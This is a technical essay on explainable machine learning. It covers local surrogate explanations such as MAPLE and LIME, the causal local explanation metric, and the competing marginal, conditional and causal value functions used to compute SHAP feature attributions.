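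The comparison is fair but incomplete. Any model can misrepresent the world, but someone who relies on an explained black box also has to worry that the explanation misrepresents the model. A black box could make up for this by being much more accurate, though Rudin's evidence suggests that is unusual for tabular data. Oh wants people to state the limits of their approximations and test them, but concedes that the paper offers no measure of how much error is acceptable.

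Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote Rudin's argument and reply that explanations can be useful to doctors without reproducing a model's reasoning. Like Lipton in 2016, they compare such explanations to the reasons human experts give. They also cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. They count this predictive ability as some degree of causal understanding of the system, which seems right as long as the claim is about the model.

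Their comparison with human experts is less helpful here. In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when the real reason is fear of what the change would do to the manager's own role. A lack of money may justify the decision, but the manager would still say no if somebody found the money. A refused loan applicant has the same problem if the lender gives her a sensible reason that played no part in the model's decision.

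Rudin allows that post-hoc explanations are sometimes good enough. She discusses a neural network that read chest x-rays and had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of x-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have made the problem impossible to miss. To catch an error like that, people need an explanation that shows them the word, even if it is wrong about other things.

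### Readable models of confounded data

The CORELS list is the whole computation, so it can't misstate what the model computes. But it can still mislead people about the causes of crime. Suppose police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. People who live there will have more prior offences on record and will be more likely to be arrested in future, even if they behave like everybody else. A rule based on prior offences would predict arrests well. If a court sealed one of a 30-year-old's four convictions, the prediction would change to no arrest, but the police would patrol his street as before.

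In another appendix, Rudin says that models of reoffending are purely predictive, and that a variable's importance in them does not reflect a causal relationship with the outcome. She even welcomes the fact that small changes in the data can produce a completely different decision tree, because an expert can then choose the most interpretable of many equally accurate trees. That is a reasonable way to choose a tool, but it would be a poor way to find out what causes crime, since the trees may use different features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici had already warned that this can happen with good models in general.

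Karimi (2026), in *Position*, groups linear models, decision trees and rule lists with LIME and SHAP, because all of them help to answer how a model turns inputs into outputs. A question such as "why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, and Karimi argues that a correct answer requires a causal model of the world. On this view, Rudin's remedy gives a more reliable answer to the question that LIME and SHAP try to answer, but it does not provide the causal model needed to answer questions about the world.

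Rudin's remedy could go further by building causal knowledge into the model. She lists causality among the kinds of knowledge that an interpretable model can be made to follow, along with physical laws and requirements that the output never fall as some input rises. A hospital could, for instance, constrain its pneumonia model so that asthma never lowers a patient's predicted risk. But doctors would have to supply that rule, because the hospital's records link asthma to lower risk.

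## Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar's view of a local explanation as a causal claim about the model

Rudin objects that people given a surrogate explanation can't tell whether it is wrong. In 2018, Plumb and colleagues proposed a way to check, at least for inputs close to the one being explained. They think a local explanation should show how the model's prediction would change if the input changed slightly.

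Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar therefore call finding a good local explanation "a causal question". Such questions are usually very difficult because most models are not causal. This one is feasible because it concerns the model's response rather than the data, and anyone with access to the model can change the input freely and observe the result.

Confounding is no problem, because whoever changes one input to the model can hold the others fixed. Lipton's doubts about learned associations don't apply either. If a pneumonia model has learned that asthma lowers risk, a good local explanation will give asthma a negative coefficient, regardless of how asthma actually affects patients.

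So in this passage, Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar defend local explanation as an attempt to answer a definite question. They also criticize how researchers evaluated explanations, because the usual score didn't test whether an explanation answered that question.

### Two ways to score an explanation

Let f be the model and g_x the explanation produced for the input x, usually a linear function. The standard score is the average error at x itself:

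$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\text{loss}(g_x(x),\, f(x))\bigr].$$

Plumb and colleagues replace it with what they call the causal local explanation metric:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; x' \sim p_x}\bigl[\text{loss}(g_x(x'),\, f(x'))\bigr].$$

Here p_x is a distribution centred on x. The analyst checks whether the explanation made for x still predicts the output at a nearby input x′.

Suppose the model is f(x) = 3x and the input is 2, so the output is 6. An explanation that gives 6 for every input has no error at x = 2, so its standard score is perfect, yet it implies that x doesn't matter. If nearby inputs differ from 2 by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the model's output changes by three times that amount, and the explanation's expected squared error is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The explanation g(x) = 3x has no error on either score. If the model's slope were 300 instead of 3, the constant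 explanation's expected squared error would be 900.

Plumb and colleagues use the same kind of constant explanation to show that an explanation can score perfectly on the standard measure and arbitrarily badly on the causal one. LIME doesn't have this problem because it already fits its linear model to nearby inputs.

The new score partly addresses Rudin's criticism. A lender can calculate it for a single applicant by running a hundred slightly altered copies of her form through the model, and can withhold the explanation if the error is large. But the score isn't enough to choose an explanation, because the black box, used as its own explanation, would have the lowest possible error. Plumb and colleagues therefore also require that a person be able to carry out the explanation's calculations and say what each one means.

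### How MAPLE works

The paper's own method, MAPLE, uses a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds into final groups called leaves. To explain a black box's prediction for x, MAPLE takes these steps:

1. It trains a forest to predict the black box's outputs on the training data.
2. It weights the training points by how often they share a leaf with x. In each tree, the points in x's leaf divide a weight of 1 equally, and MAPLE averages the weights over the trees. Suppose there are two trees, and x shares a leaf with 4 training points in one and 10 in the other. A point in both leaves gets (1/4 + 1/10)/2 = 0.175, and a point only in the larger leaf gets 0.05.
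3. It selects features by looking at the first split in each tree. A feature gets credit for how much those splits reduce the variation in the outputs. MAPLE keeps the features with the most credit, and chooses how many to keep by testing its accuracy on held-out data.
4. It fits a linear function of those features to the black box's outputs, minimising the weighted sum of squared errors. The coefficients are the explanation.

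LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but to altered copies of the input, whereas MAPLE fits its model to real cases and uses the forest to determine which are near the input.

MAPLE does not need a black box if an analyst trains it on the real outcomes. Its linear function then both makes and explains the prediction. Plumb and colleagues found these predictions at least as accurate as those of the underlying forest on seven of eight datasets.

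A zero coefficient can mislead, but MAPLE provides a way to detect this. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with an income below $40,000 and ignores income above that. For an applicant on $42,000, the trees will probably split near $40,000, so her highest-weighted neighbours all earn more than that and the fitted slope for income is about zero. That slope is correct for small changes, but her income still keeps her from being refused. The warning sign is her neighbours' incomes, which lie mostly on one side of hers, from $40,000 to perhaps $60,000. Plumb and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data with a step function, but not on a real dataset.

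### The comparison with LIME

Plumb and colleagues tested both methods on eight small public datasets, using support vector regression as the black box. They scaled the features and outcomes to a variance of 1. For each test input they drew five nearby inputs, shifting every feature by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ = 0.1. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, averaged over 25 trials. The last column shows which method did significantly better when they repeated the test with σ = 0.25.

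| Dataset | Features | LIME error, σ = 0.1 | MAPLE error, σ = 0.1 | Better at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 | MAPLE |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 | MAPLE |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 | MAPLE |
| Winequality-red | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 | MAPLE |
| Day | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 | neither |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 | LIME |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 | LIME |
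| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 | LIME |

In the narrow neighbourhood, MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on every dataset except Crimes, where the difference was not statistically significant. Its error was much lower on the datasets with few features, but only 4% to 7% lower on Music and Communities. In the wider neighbourhood, LIME had the lower error on all three datasets with many features.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether either method works well, because the comparison didn't include the useless explanation that just repeats the model's output at x. If the model were linear, with independent features and everything scaled to a variance of 1, that explanation would have an error of 0.1 at σ = 0.1, which is smaller than every error in the table. It might have done worse on the real models, which weren't linear and had correlated features.

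A fitted line may do worse than a constant because it misses the model's output at x, even before anyone changes the input. Later results suggest that this was often the main problem. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020) renamed the two scores point fidelity and neighbourhood fidelity and reported both for neural networks, again with σ = 0.1. On Housing, LIME's mean squared error was 0.14 both at the input itself and nearby. The same method won under the old score and the new one on five of the six datasets from the 2018 study, and the two methods were nearly tied on the sixth.

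The new score changed the results much only on Communities, where MAPLE's error rose from 0.16 at the input to 0.31 nearby, while LIME's rose only from 0.10 to 0.11. LIME also did better on Music, so MAPLE's narrow leads on these two datasets in 2018 did not carry over to neural networks. MAPLE kept its lead on Autompgs, Housing and Winequality-red.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

The winner depends on p_x, as the switch at σ = 0.25 shows. The explanation can depend on p_x too. For f(x) = x³ near x = 0, the line with the smallest expected squared error has a slope of 3σ², which is 0.03 if σ = 0.1 and 3 if σ = 1. An analyst could truthfully report that x hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on σ.

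Sarpong and Commey draw this lesson from MAPLE, writing that locality is a modelling assumption about which perturbations should represent nearby counterfactuals. Their point is also a version of Lipton and Chai's complaint that nobody has justified the inputs that attribution methods use. Researchers who use the new metric must at least state which perturbations they chose.

Plumb and colleagues consider σ = 0.25 unreasonably wide when there are many features. At that setting, most values of a single feature fall within about a sixth of its full range, but with more features, it is more likely that some fall outside. The objection is fair, but the same reasoning counts against σ = 0.1. With p features, a nearby input typically lies about σ√p from the original. This distance is 1.0 for the 103 features of Communities at σ = 0.1, and 0.7 for the 8 features of Autompgs at σ = 0.25.

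Shrinking the neighbourhood causes a different problem for methods that learn from a fixed set of real cases. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020), which Plumb and Talwalkar co-wrote, points out that MAPLE may overfit. If only a few training points lie near x, a line can fit them closely and still fail on new ones. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the average error for new cases, which is the training error plus a term that grows as the neighbourhoods overlap less. Wide neighbourhoods keep that term small, but a straight line may then fit badly. In their experiments, which used their own fitting procedure, widening the neighbourhood always raised the training error but over some ranges lowered the error on new cases.

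I would not expect any general rule to settle the width.

 An applicant who wants to know what a $500 raise would do needs a narrower neighbourhood than one who is thinking of changing careers.

### Correlated features

The metric shifts each feature independently, although real features tend to move together. Suppose that in a lender's data, income (scaled) is always exactly the negative of debt, and that the model's output is minus the debt. An explanation that gives debt a coefficient of −1 and one that gives income a coefficient of +1 make the same predictions for every real applicant, but only the first describes what the model does. When the metric shifts both features independently with σ = 0.1, the first explanation has no error and the second has an expected squared error of 0.02.

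To find this out, the analyst has to invent applicants with both high incomes and high debts. Li and colleagues object that models can be unstable on such inputs, so the score may reward an explanation for fitting noise that has nothing to do with the model's actual task. Their alternative, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, takes the explanation made for a nearby point x′ and tests it on a real case x:

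$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr].$$

All the testing then happens at realistic inputs. But the mirrored score can't separate the two explanations in the lending example, because they agree at every realistic input. It suits someone who wants to predict the model's decisions about ordinary applicants, and it could fail someone who wants to know which field the model uses. (The same choice arises for SHAP, where Janzing and colleagues defend artificial inputs on causal grounds.)

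MAPLE has this weakness too. Plumb and colleagues justify local explanation on the grounds that we can freely change a model's inputs, yet MAPLE runs the black box only on training points, so it is closer to an observational study of the model than to an experiment. Such a study has the big advantage that the model has no hidden inputs, but MAPLE loses some of that advantage when it discards features. If it drops debt and keeps income, the coefficient for income will absorb some of the effect of debt, much as race could absorb the effect of exact age in ProPublica's regression. On the Day dataset, MAPLE kept an average of about 2.5 of 15 features.

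### Later benchmarks

Later tests of MAPLE gave mixed results, partly because they measured different things. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, used artificial data with a known distribution. One of their five measures, infidelity, is close to the causal metric. To compute it, they added random noise to the input and compared the actual change in output with the change predicted from the scores. For a neural network, MAPLE had the best infidelity, at 0.019, against 0.050 for SHAP and 0.053 for LIME.

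Another measure, faithfulness, is the correlation between the scores and how much the expected output changes when the analyst removes each feature. On the same network, SHAP scored 0.65, LIME 0.52 and MAPLE 0.48. For a decision tree trained on simulated wine data, SHAP scored 0.53, LIME 0.37 and MAPLE 0.03, hardly better than random scores. A decision tree is a step function, and Plumb and colleagues had warned that local explanations work poorly for such functions. Liu and colleagues still judged MAPLE the most consistent method across the five measures on the neural network.

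Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models whose outputs are sums of separate terms, so they knew exactly what each term contributed. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the scores are in the right proportions. In tests on four real datasets, SHAP's error never exceeded 0.05, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95 and MAPLE's from 0.27 to 0.96. They also found that a method could reproduce the output accurately and still get the contributions wrong.

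This result counts against reading MAPLE's coefficients as shares of the prediction, but it is weaker evidence on whether they answer the question that Plumb and colleagues asked. To get a contribution from MAPLE, Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. If a model contains the term x² and x is 2, the term contributes 4. Its slope there is also 4, so a perfect local explanation would give a contribution of 4 × 2 = 8 and be counted as wrong. In an earlier version, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), Carmichael and Scheirer note that a feature can have a negative slope and a positive contribution.

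### Predicting the model and explaining it

One published NeurIPS review of Plumb and colleagues' paper doubted that a good score on the causal metric would convince a human user that an explanation was interpretable. The reviewer also found the paper's definition of interpretability too narrow, since it covers whether a person can carry out the calculations but not whether they can draw inferences from them. Another reviewer recommended only marginal acceptance, mainly because the datasets were small (the largest had 2,214 examples).

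The first doubt has become more pressing as researchers compete on neighbourhood error. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a nonlinear surrogate had significantly lower errors than LIME on all the datasets and classifiers tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores surrogates by R² on perturbed inputs. This at least penalises the useless constant explanation, which can't score above 0. On a diabetes dataset, a neural decision tree scored 0.92 and a linear surrogate 0.89, but a person may well learn more from the linear surrogate, which has one coefficient per feature.

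Plumb, Al-Shedivat, Talwalkar and colleagues later trained neural networks with a penalty for outputs that a straight line fits badly near the training points, which makes the networks easier to explain locally. They then asked people to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, with an explanation at each step. The 54 participants in the analysis needed an average of 8.0 changes with the penalised network and 11.5 with an ordinary one. 28 participants found the explanations for the penalised network more useful, and 11 preferred the others. These results support neighbourhood fidelity as a guide to usefulness, but the study had no group without explanations, and the target might have been easier to reach with the penalised network even without them.

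Chen, Johnson and colleagues, again including Plumb and Talwalkar, did have such a group in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). They asked participants whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature rose, which is almost exactly the causal question from 2018. Each group had 20 people. Those who saw LIME explanations were right 69% of the time, compared with 49% for those who saw no explanation and 41% for those who saw SHAP scores. A positive SHAP score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output.

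The order was different when Chen and colleagues asked people to find a fault in the training data, where somebody had filled in missing ages with the average age. People given SHAP scores were right 67% of the time, and people given LIME explanations 48%. So a method that helps people predict how a model responds to a changed input may not help them find faults in its training data.

Researchers now ask a similar question about language models' explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor guesses how a model will answer an altered question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The improvement from the first guess to the second measures what the explanation adds, which the 2018 comparison of MAPLE with LIME could not show.

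## How absent features should be filled in, and why that is a causal question

In the first SHAP example, a lender's model gave an average prediction of a 40% chance of repayment when an applicant's income was known but her debt was not. The software calculates this figure by filling in the debt field with different values and averaging the predictions. It can use everyone's debts or only those of people with her income. This choice can determine whether a feature gets any credit, and researchers still disagree about which option is right.

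### Two rules and a copied coin

Let x be the input to explain, S the set of features that count as known, and X a random case from the data. The marginal rule draws the absent features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here x_S stands for the input's own values on the known features, and the other term for random values on the rest. The conditional rule averages only over cases that match the input on the known features:

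$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". If the features are independent, both rules give the same scores.

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with two features. Suppose X1 is a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1, and X2 is always a copy of it. The model is f = X1, so it ignores X2. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

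| Known features | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 only | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when X2 alone is known. The marginal rule still draws X1 from all the flips, so the expected output stays at 0.5. When X2 = 1, the conditional rule sets X1 to 1 as well, so the expected output rises to 1.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Under the marginal rule, X1 contributes 0.5 in either order and X2 contributes nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0). Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so the scores are (0.25, 0.25). Both pairs sum to 0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.5.

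The marginal scores measure how much the output depends on what someone enters in each field, while the conditional scores measure how much one can learn about the output from each value. Someone who saw only X2 would know the output as surely as someone who saw only X1.

The conditional scores only seem to break Shapley's axiom that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the value function v, not to the model f. Under the conditional rule, v changes when X2 becomes known, so X2 gets credit, but that credit is not evidence that the model uses X2. *Null importance* (2026) concludes more generally that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function.

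### The causal argument for the marginal rule

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so their software assumed that features were independent and used the marginal rule as an approximation. Other researchers then looked for better approximations. Janzing and colleagues wanted this search to stop because they thought the marginal rule was already correct.

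Suppose a hidden common cause makes three inputs rise and fall together, and all three affect an output Y. A high value of X1 is then evidence that X2 and X3 are high too, so E[Y | X1 = x1] combines the effect of X1 with theirs. Someone who sets X1 by hand learns nothing about X2 and X3, which keep their usual joint distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \sum_{a,\,b} P(X_2 = a,\, X_3 = b)\;\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1 = x_1,\, X_2 = a,\, X_3 = b].$$

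Here a and b run over the possible values of X2 and X3. This is the marginal rule with only X1 known. The conditional rule instead weights each pair of values by how common it is among cases where X1 = x1.

In most applications, someone has to defend the causal graph behind such a formula. Here the only arrows that matter run from the model's inputs to its output, and overwriting an input cuts its link to the real quantity it normally records.

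For the same reason, "interventional" SHAP supports only model-level causal claims. Suppose a different model reads only X2, and a machine always turns the second coin to match the first. The marginal rule gives X1 no credit. Yet anyone who turned over the real first coin would change the second coin, and the prediction with it. (Some later rules use a causal graph to give the first coin credit.)

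Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, describe the marginal rule as an intervention on a graph with no arrows between the features. If X2 actually depends on X1, the rule can produce pairs of values that would never occur, even after a real intervention. They also tested three versions of SHAP on data with a column that leaked the outcome without causing it. All three gave that column a large score, between 0.37 and 0.70, though its true causal effect was zero. The scores correctly showed that the model relied on the column.

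Janzing and colleagues support their argument with experiments on linear models, in which they define a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one experiment, they repeatedly picked four features from a dataset of smartphone movement readings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal scores came closer to the true contributions than the conditional scores did. But for a linear model, the marginal rule gives exactly that product, apart from sampling error, so this result was almost guaranteed. The experiments mainly show how much the conditional scores can differ from the true contributions, and the case for the marginal rule depends on the causal argument.

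### Kumar and colleagues' catch-22

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that both rules have serious faults. They start from a disagreement about indirect influence. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use race but uses the applicant's neighbourhood, which largely reveals race. Some researchers want an explanation to give race credit, since redlining discriminates by race through neighbourhood. Others find it paradoxical to credit an input the model doesn't use. The conditional rule suits the first group and the marginal rule suits the second.

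The conditional rule needs a separate distribution for every set of known features, or 2^d distributions for d features. Analysts have to model these distributions themselves, because the model they want to explain may not contain them.

The scores also depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an applicant has both a job and a clean credit record, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a job, half have a clean record, and the two are independent. For an applicant with both, each feature gets 0.375. Now suppose a second column repeats the credit record. Under the conditional rule, the score for the job rises to 0.417, while the credit record and its copy get 0.167 each. The job now scores higher than the credit record, though the model and the applicant are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one column is a protected attribute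 and the other is a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results.

The marginal rule avoids this problem, since filling in a column that the model ignores doesn't change its output. But the rule runs the model on off-distribution inputs, which are artificial inputs unlike anything in the training data. Kumar and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the third feature is always the product of the first two. To find the expected output when only the first two are known, the marginal rule draws the third from other cases, so it will almost never equal their product. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, but its outputs on them still affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues add that a developer can exploit this by making a discriminatory model behave differently on artificial inputs, so that its explanations look fair.

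They also argue that Shapley values can mislead even when the features are independent, so that the choice of rule makes no difference. If a model multiplies features that all average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is very large and the rest are small. In another example, the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x averages 0 with a variance of 1. For a person with x = 1, the Shapley value of x is +2, which might suggest raising x further. But the output is already at its maximum, so any change to x would lower it.

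### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues reply that having two rules isn't a flaw, because each suits a different kind of question. They recommend the marginal rule to people interested in a particular model, and the conditional rule to people who use the model only to learn about a natural process.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with health records from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The marginal rule gave body mass index no credit. The conditional rule gave it some, and gave the other features less, because it is correlated with them. Chen and colleagues think this could help detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive feature that its developers removed.

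For the "true to the model" case, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the feature's average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking by marginal Shapley values.

This result was also close to inevitable, because the test measured how the log odds of default change when someone sets a feature to its average, and in a model of this kind the marginal score equals that change. The test does confirm that the marginal scores suit a person who can edit single fields on the form, but a real applicant can't do that.

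For the "true to the data" case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that gives most features a weight of zero. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may drop the one that affects the response. The conditional rule gives some of the credit to the dropped genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did.

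The conditional rule did better here because it partly made up for an unsuitable model. Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement by keeping the marginal rule and replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes. That took seconds, while the estimation required for the conditional rule took six hours.

The experiment also left out confounding. The simulated response depended only on the 40 genes and random noise, so a gene could be associated with it only if it was one of the 40 or correlated with them. In real patients, the severity of the disease might affect both the genes and the response. If so, the conditional rule would assign importance to genes that have no effect on the response. An explanation that is "true to the data" reflects the associations in the data, which is useful for choosing which genes to test but doesn't replace the test.

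### Explanations that stay close to the data

The strongest evidence against the marginal rule comes from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Later accounts disagree about their method. Sarpong and Commey describe it as an intervention restricted to realistic inputs, but the paper's value function is the conditional rule. Frye and colleagues call it "on-manifold" because it runs the model only on inputs that could come from the data.

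They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. They trained an outlier detector, which identified every case correctly, and then generated explanations for why it flagged the outliers. A correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features. About a quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test even with very little noise, and two-thirds failed with the most noise. The conditional rule failed far less often.

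The marginal rule failed because it combines values from different cases. Putting readings of 0 from one case next to readings of 1 from another creates new outliers, which the detector also flags. The resulting scores still correctly describe how the detector responds to such mixtures, but that isn't what someone wants to know about a flagged case. This example is awkward for Chen and colleagues' slogan because the conditional rule gives the better answer even though the question is about a particular model's decision.

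Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the conditional scores were similar for both networks. They conclude that the marginal rule can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute.

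The conditional rule has the opposite problem. If a model predicted income from working hours alone, and men and women in the data worked different hours, sex would still get credit. The score wouldn't show whether the model used hours for a legitimate reason or as a stand-in for sex.

Frye and colleagues also prove that if the model is as good as possible, meaning f gives the true probability of each outcome, the conditional rule makes v(S) the probability of the outcome given the known features, p(y | x_S). The scores then describe how well each feature predicts the outcome, an association that Lipton warned against reading as a cause. To check this, they used survey data to predict LSD use from ten other yes-or-no answers. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional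 scores of a single model.

Two of Janzing's co-authors later accepted part of the objection. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, note that a model could be perfect on realistic inputs and still get misleading marginal scores because of how it behaves elsewhere. They keep the intervention but discard the unrealistic results:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

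Here Z is the region that counts as realistic, which an analyst can train a classifier to recognise. Taufiq and colleagues report that their scores are much less sensitive to correlations between features than the conditional rule's scores are.

The compromise can't help when one feature is an exact copy of another. In the coin example, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic. Setting X2 to 1 and discarding the unrealistic pairs leaves only (1, 1), and the scores are (0.25, 0.25) again. Finding out which of two identical columns a model uses requires giving it an input in which they differ. *RelShap* (2026) proposes a related restriction, which excludes combinations that break known relationships between fields and works with either rule.

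### A causal reading of the conditional rule

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues for the marginal rule. For two features, the conditional scores are the average of two sets of causal scores, one that assumes X1 affects X2 and one that assumes X2 affects X1. In the coin example, an arrow from X1 to X2 gives (0.5, 0) and an arrow from X2 to X1 gives (0, 0.5), so the conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25).

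Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule turns every correlation into a pair of opposite causal effects and is therefore "fundamentally flawed". If a linear model of two standardised features with correlation ρ ignores X1 and gives X2 a coefficient of β, the rule still gives X1 a score of ρβx₁/2. That is an error of 0.4 when ρ = 0.8, β = 1 and x₁ = 1.

The identity is correct, but it refutes the conditional rule only if explanations are meant to describe causes, as Rozenfeld assumes. Someone can ask how much we learn about the prediction from a feature without assuming any causal arrows, and 0.4 is a reasonable answer to that question.

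Rozenfeld regards the marginal rule's faults as practical problems caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly. That is fair when unusual combinations of features are merely rare, but less convincing for Rozenfeld's own example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. No such person exists, so more data wouldn't help and no output would be right.

### Current practice

In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) writes that the choice of rule for filling in absent features "is not a settled matter" and that the rules estimate different quantities. Gnasso accepts the causal case for the marginal rule but prefers the conditional rule for finding which features carry information about the prediction. According to *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), researchers have only recently begun to propose theoretical criteria for choosing a value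 function.

Practice is divided too. Gnasso notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP, the SHAP software for models built from decision trees, use the marginal rule by default, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional rule "has become standard". A reader who sees only the words "SHAP values" therefore can't tell whether a high score means the model uses a feature. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to name the rule they used, which would at least solve that problem.

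TreeSHAP's older method, which follows the paths that training cases took through each tree, is hard to classify. Kumar and colleagues count it as conditional, although they say it can't credit features missing from the trees. Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed the marginal ones. Flaxman and colleagues report in *FADO* that the choice among SHAP versions made little difference, but they compared this method with two marginal versions, so their result is weak evidence about a full conditional rule.

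The choice of rule may matter less to people who use the scores. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of filling in absent features, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight reliably made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. With the conditional rule, the odds that a reviewer reported higher confidence were 58% greater than with no explanation, while the marginal rule had no clear effect on confidence. The comparison was not quite even, because reviewers saw fast approximations of the scores, which identified the top feature correctly 80% of the time for the marginal rule but only 63% of the time for the conditional rule.

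## Adding a causal graph to feature attribution

A raise would probably change a loan applicant's savings and debts too, which the marginal rule ignores. The conditional rule takes such effects into account, but it also includes correlations that aren't effects. If older applicants tend to have larger savings, large savings raise the applicant's expected age under this rule, though saving money doesn't make anyone older. Several researchers therefore ask the user to supply a causal graph of how the features affect one another.

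Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, describes adding a causal graph as asking a different question. The marginal rule is used to answer "Why did my model predict a person has cancer?", while a causal graph makes it possible to ask what caused the model to predict cancer. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke, and the model uses only whether they smoke. The gene gets no credit under the marginal rule but gets some when the causal graph is included.

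Most of these methods still explain the model's output, but their claims are partly about the world because they concern how the prediction would change if a real quantity changed, along with the things it affects. Two later methods, do-Shapley and cc-Shapley, explain the real outcome instead.

### Causes before effects

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages a feature's contributions only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, and fills in absent features with the conditional rule. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, while an effect gets credit only for what it adds to what its causes already reveal.

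This breaks one of Shapley's axioms, symmetry, which requires equal scores for features that always contribute equally. Frye and colleagues willingly give it up. If one feature completely determines another, they think people may well want to give the cause all the credit.

The user can supply a partial causal ordering of the features instead of a full graph. Frye and colleagues tried this with a neural network that predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

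The target is the model's output, so this result describes the network, not the labour market. It also counts everything sex predicts, whether or not sex causes it. That may matter little for sex, which is fixed before birth, but a user might also put education first, and education shares many causes with the features that come after it.

Frye and colleagues also describe the reverse order, which favours immediate causes. They use a version of it to test for discrimination by checking whether a sensitive attribute affects the output other than through variables the user considers legitimate.

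### Absent features under an intervention

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change how absent features are filled in:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

Janzing and colleagues applied the same intervention to the numbers entered into the model, which gave the marginal rule. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real features, so setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes.

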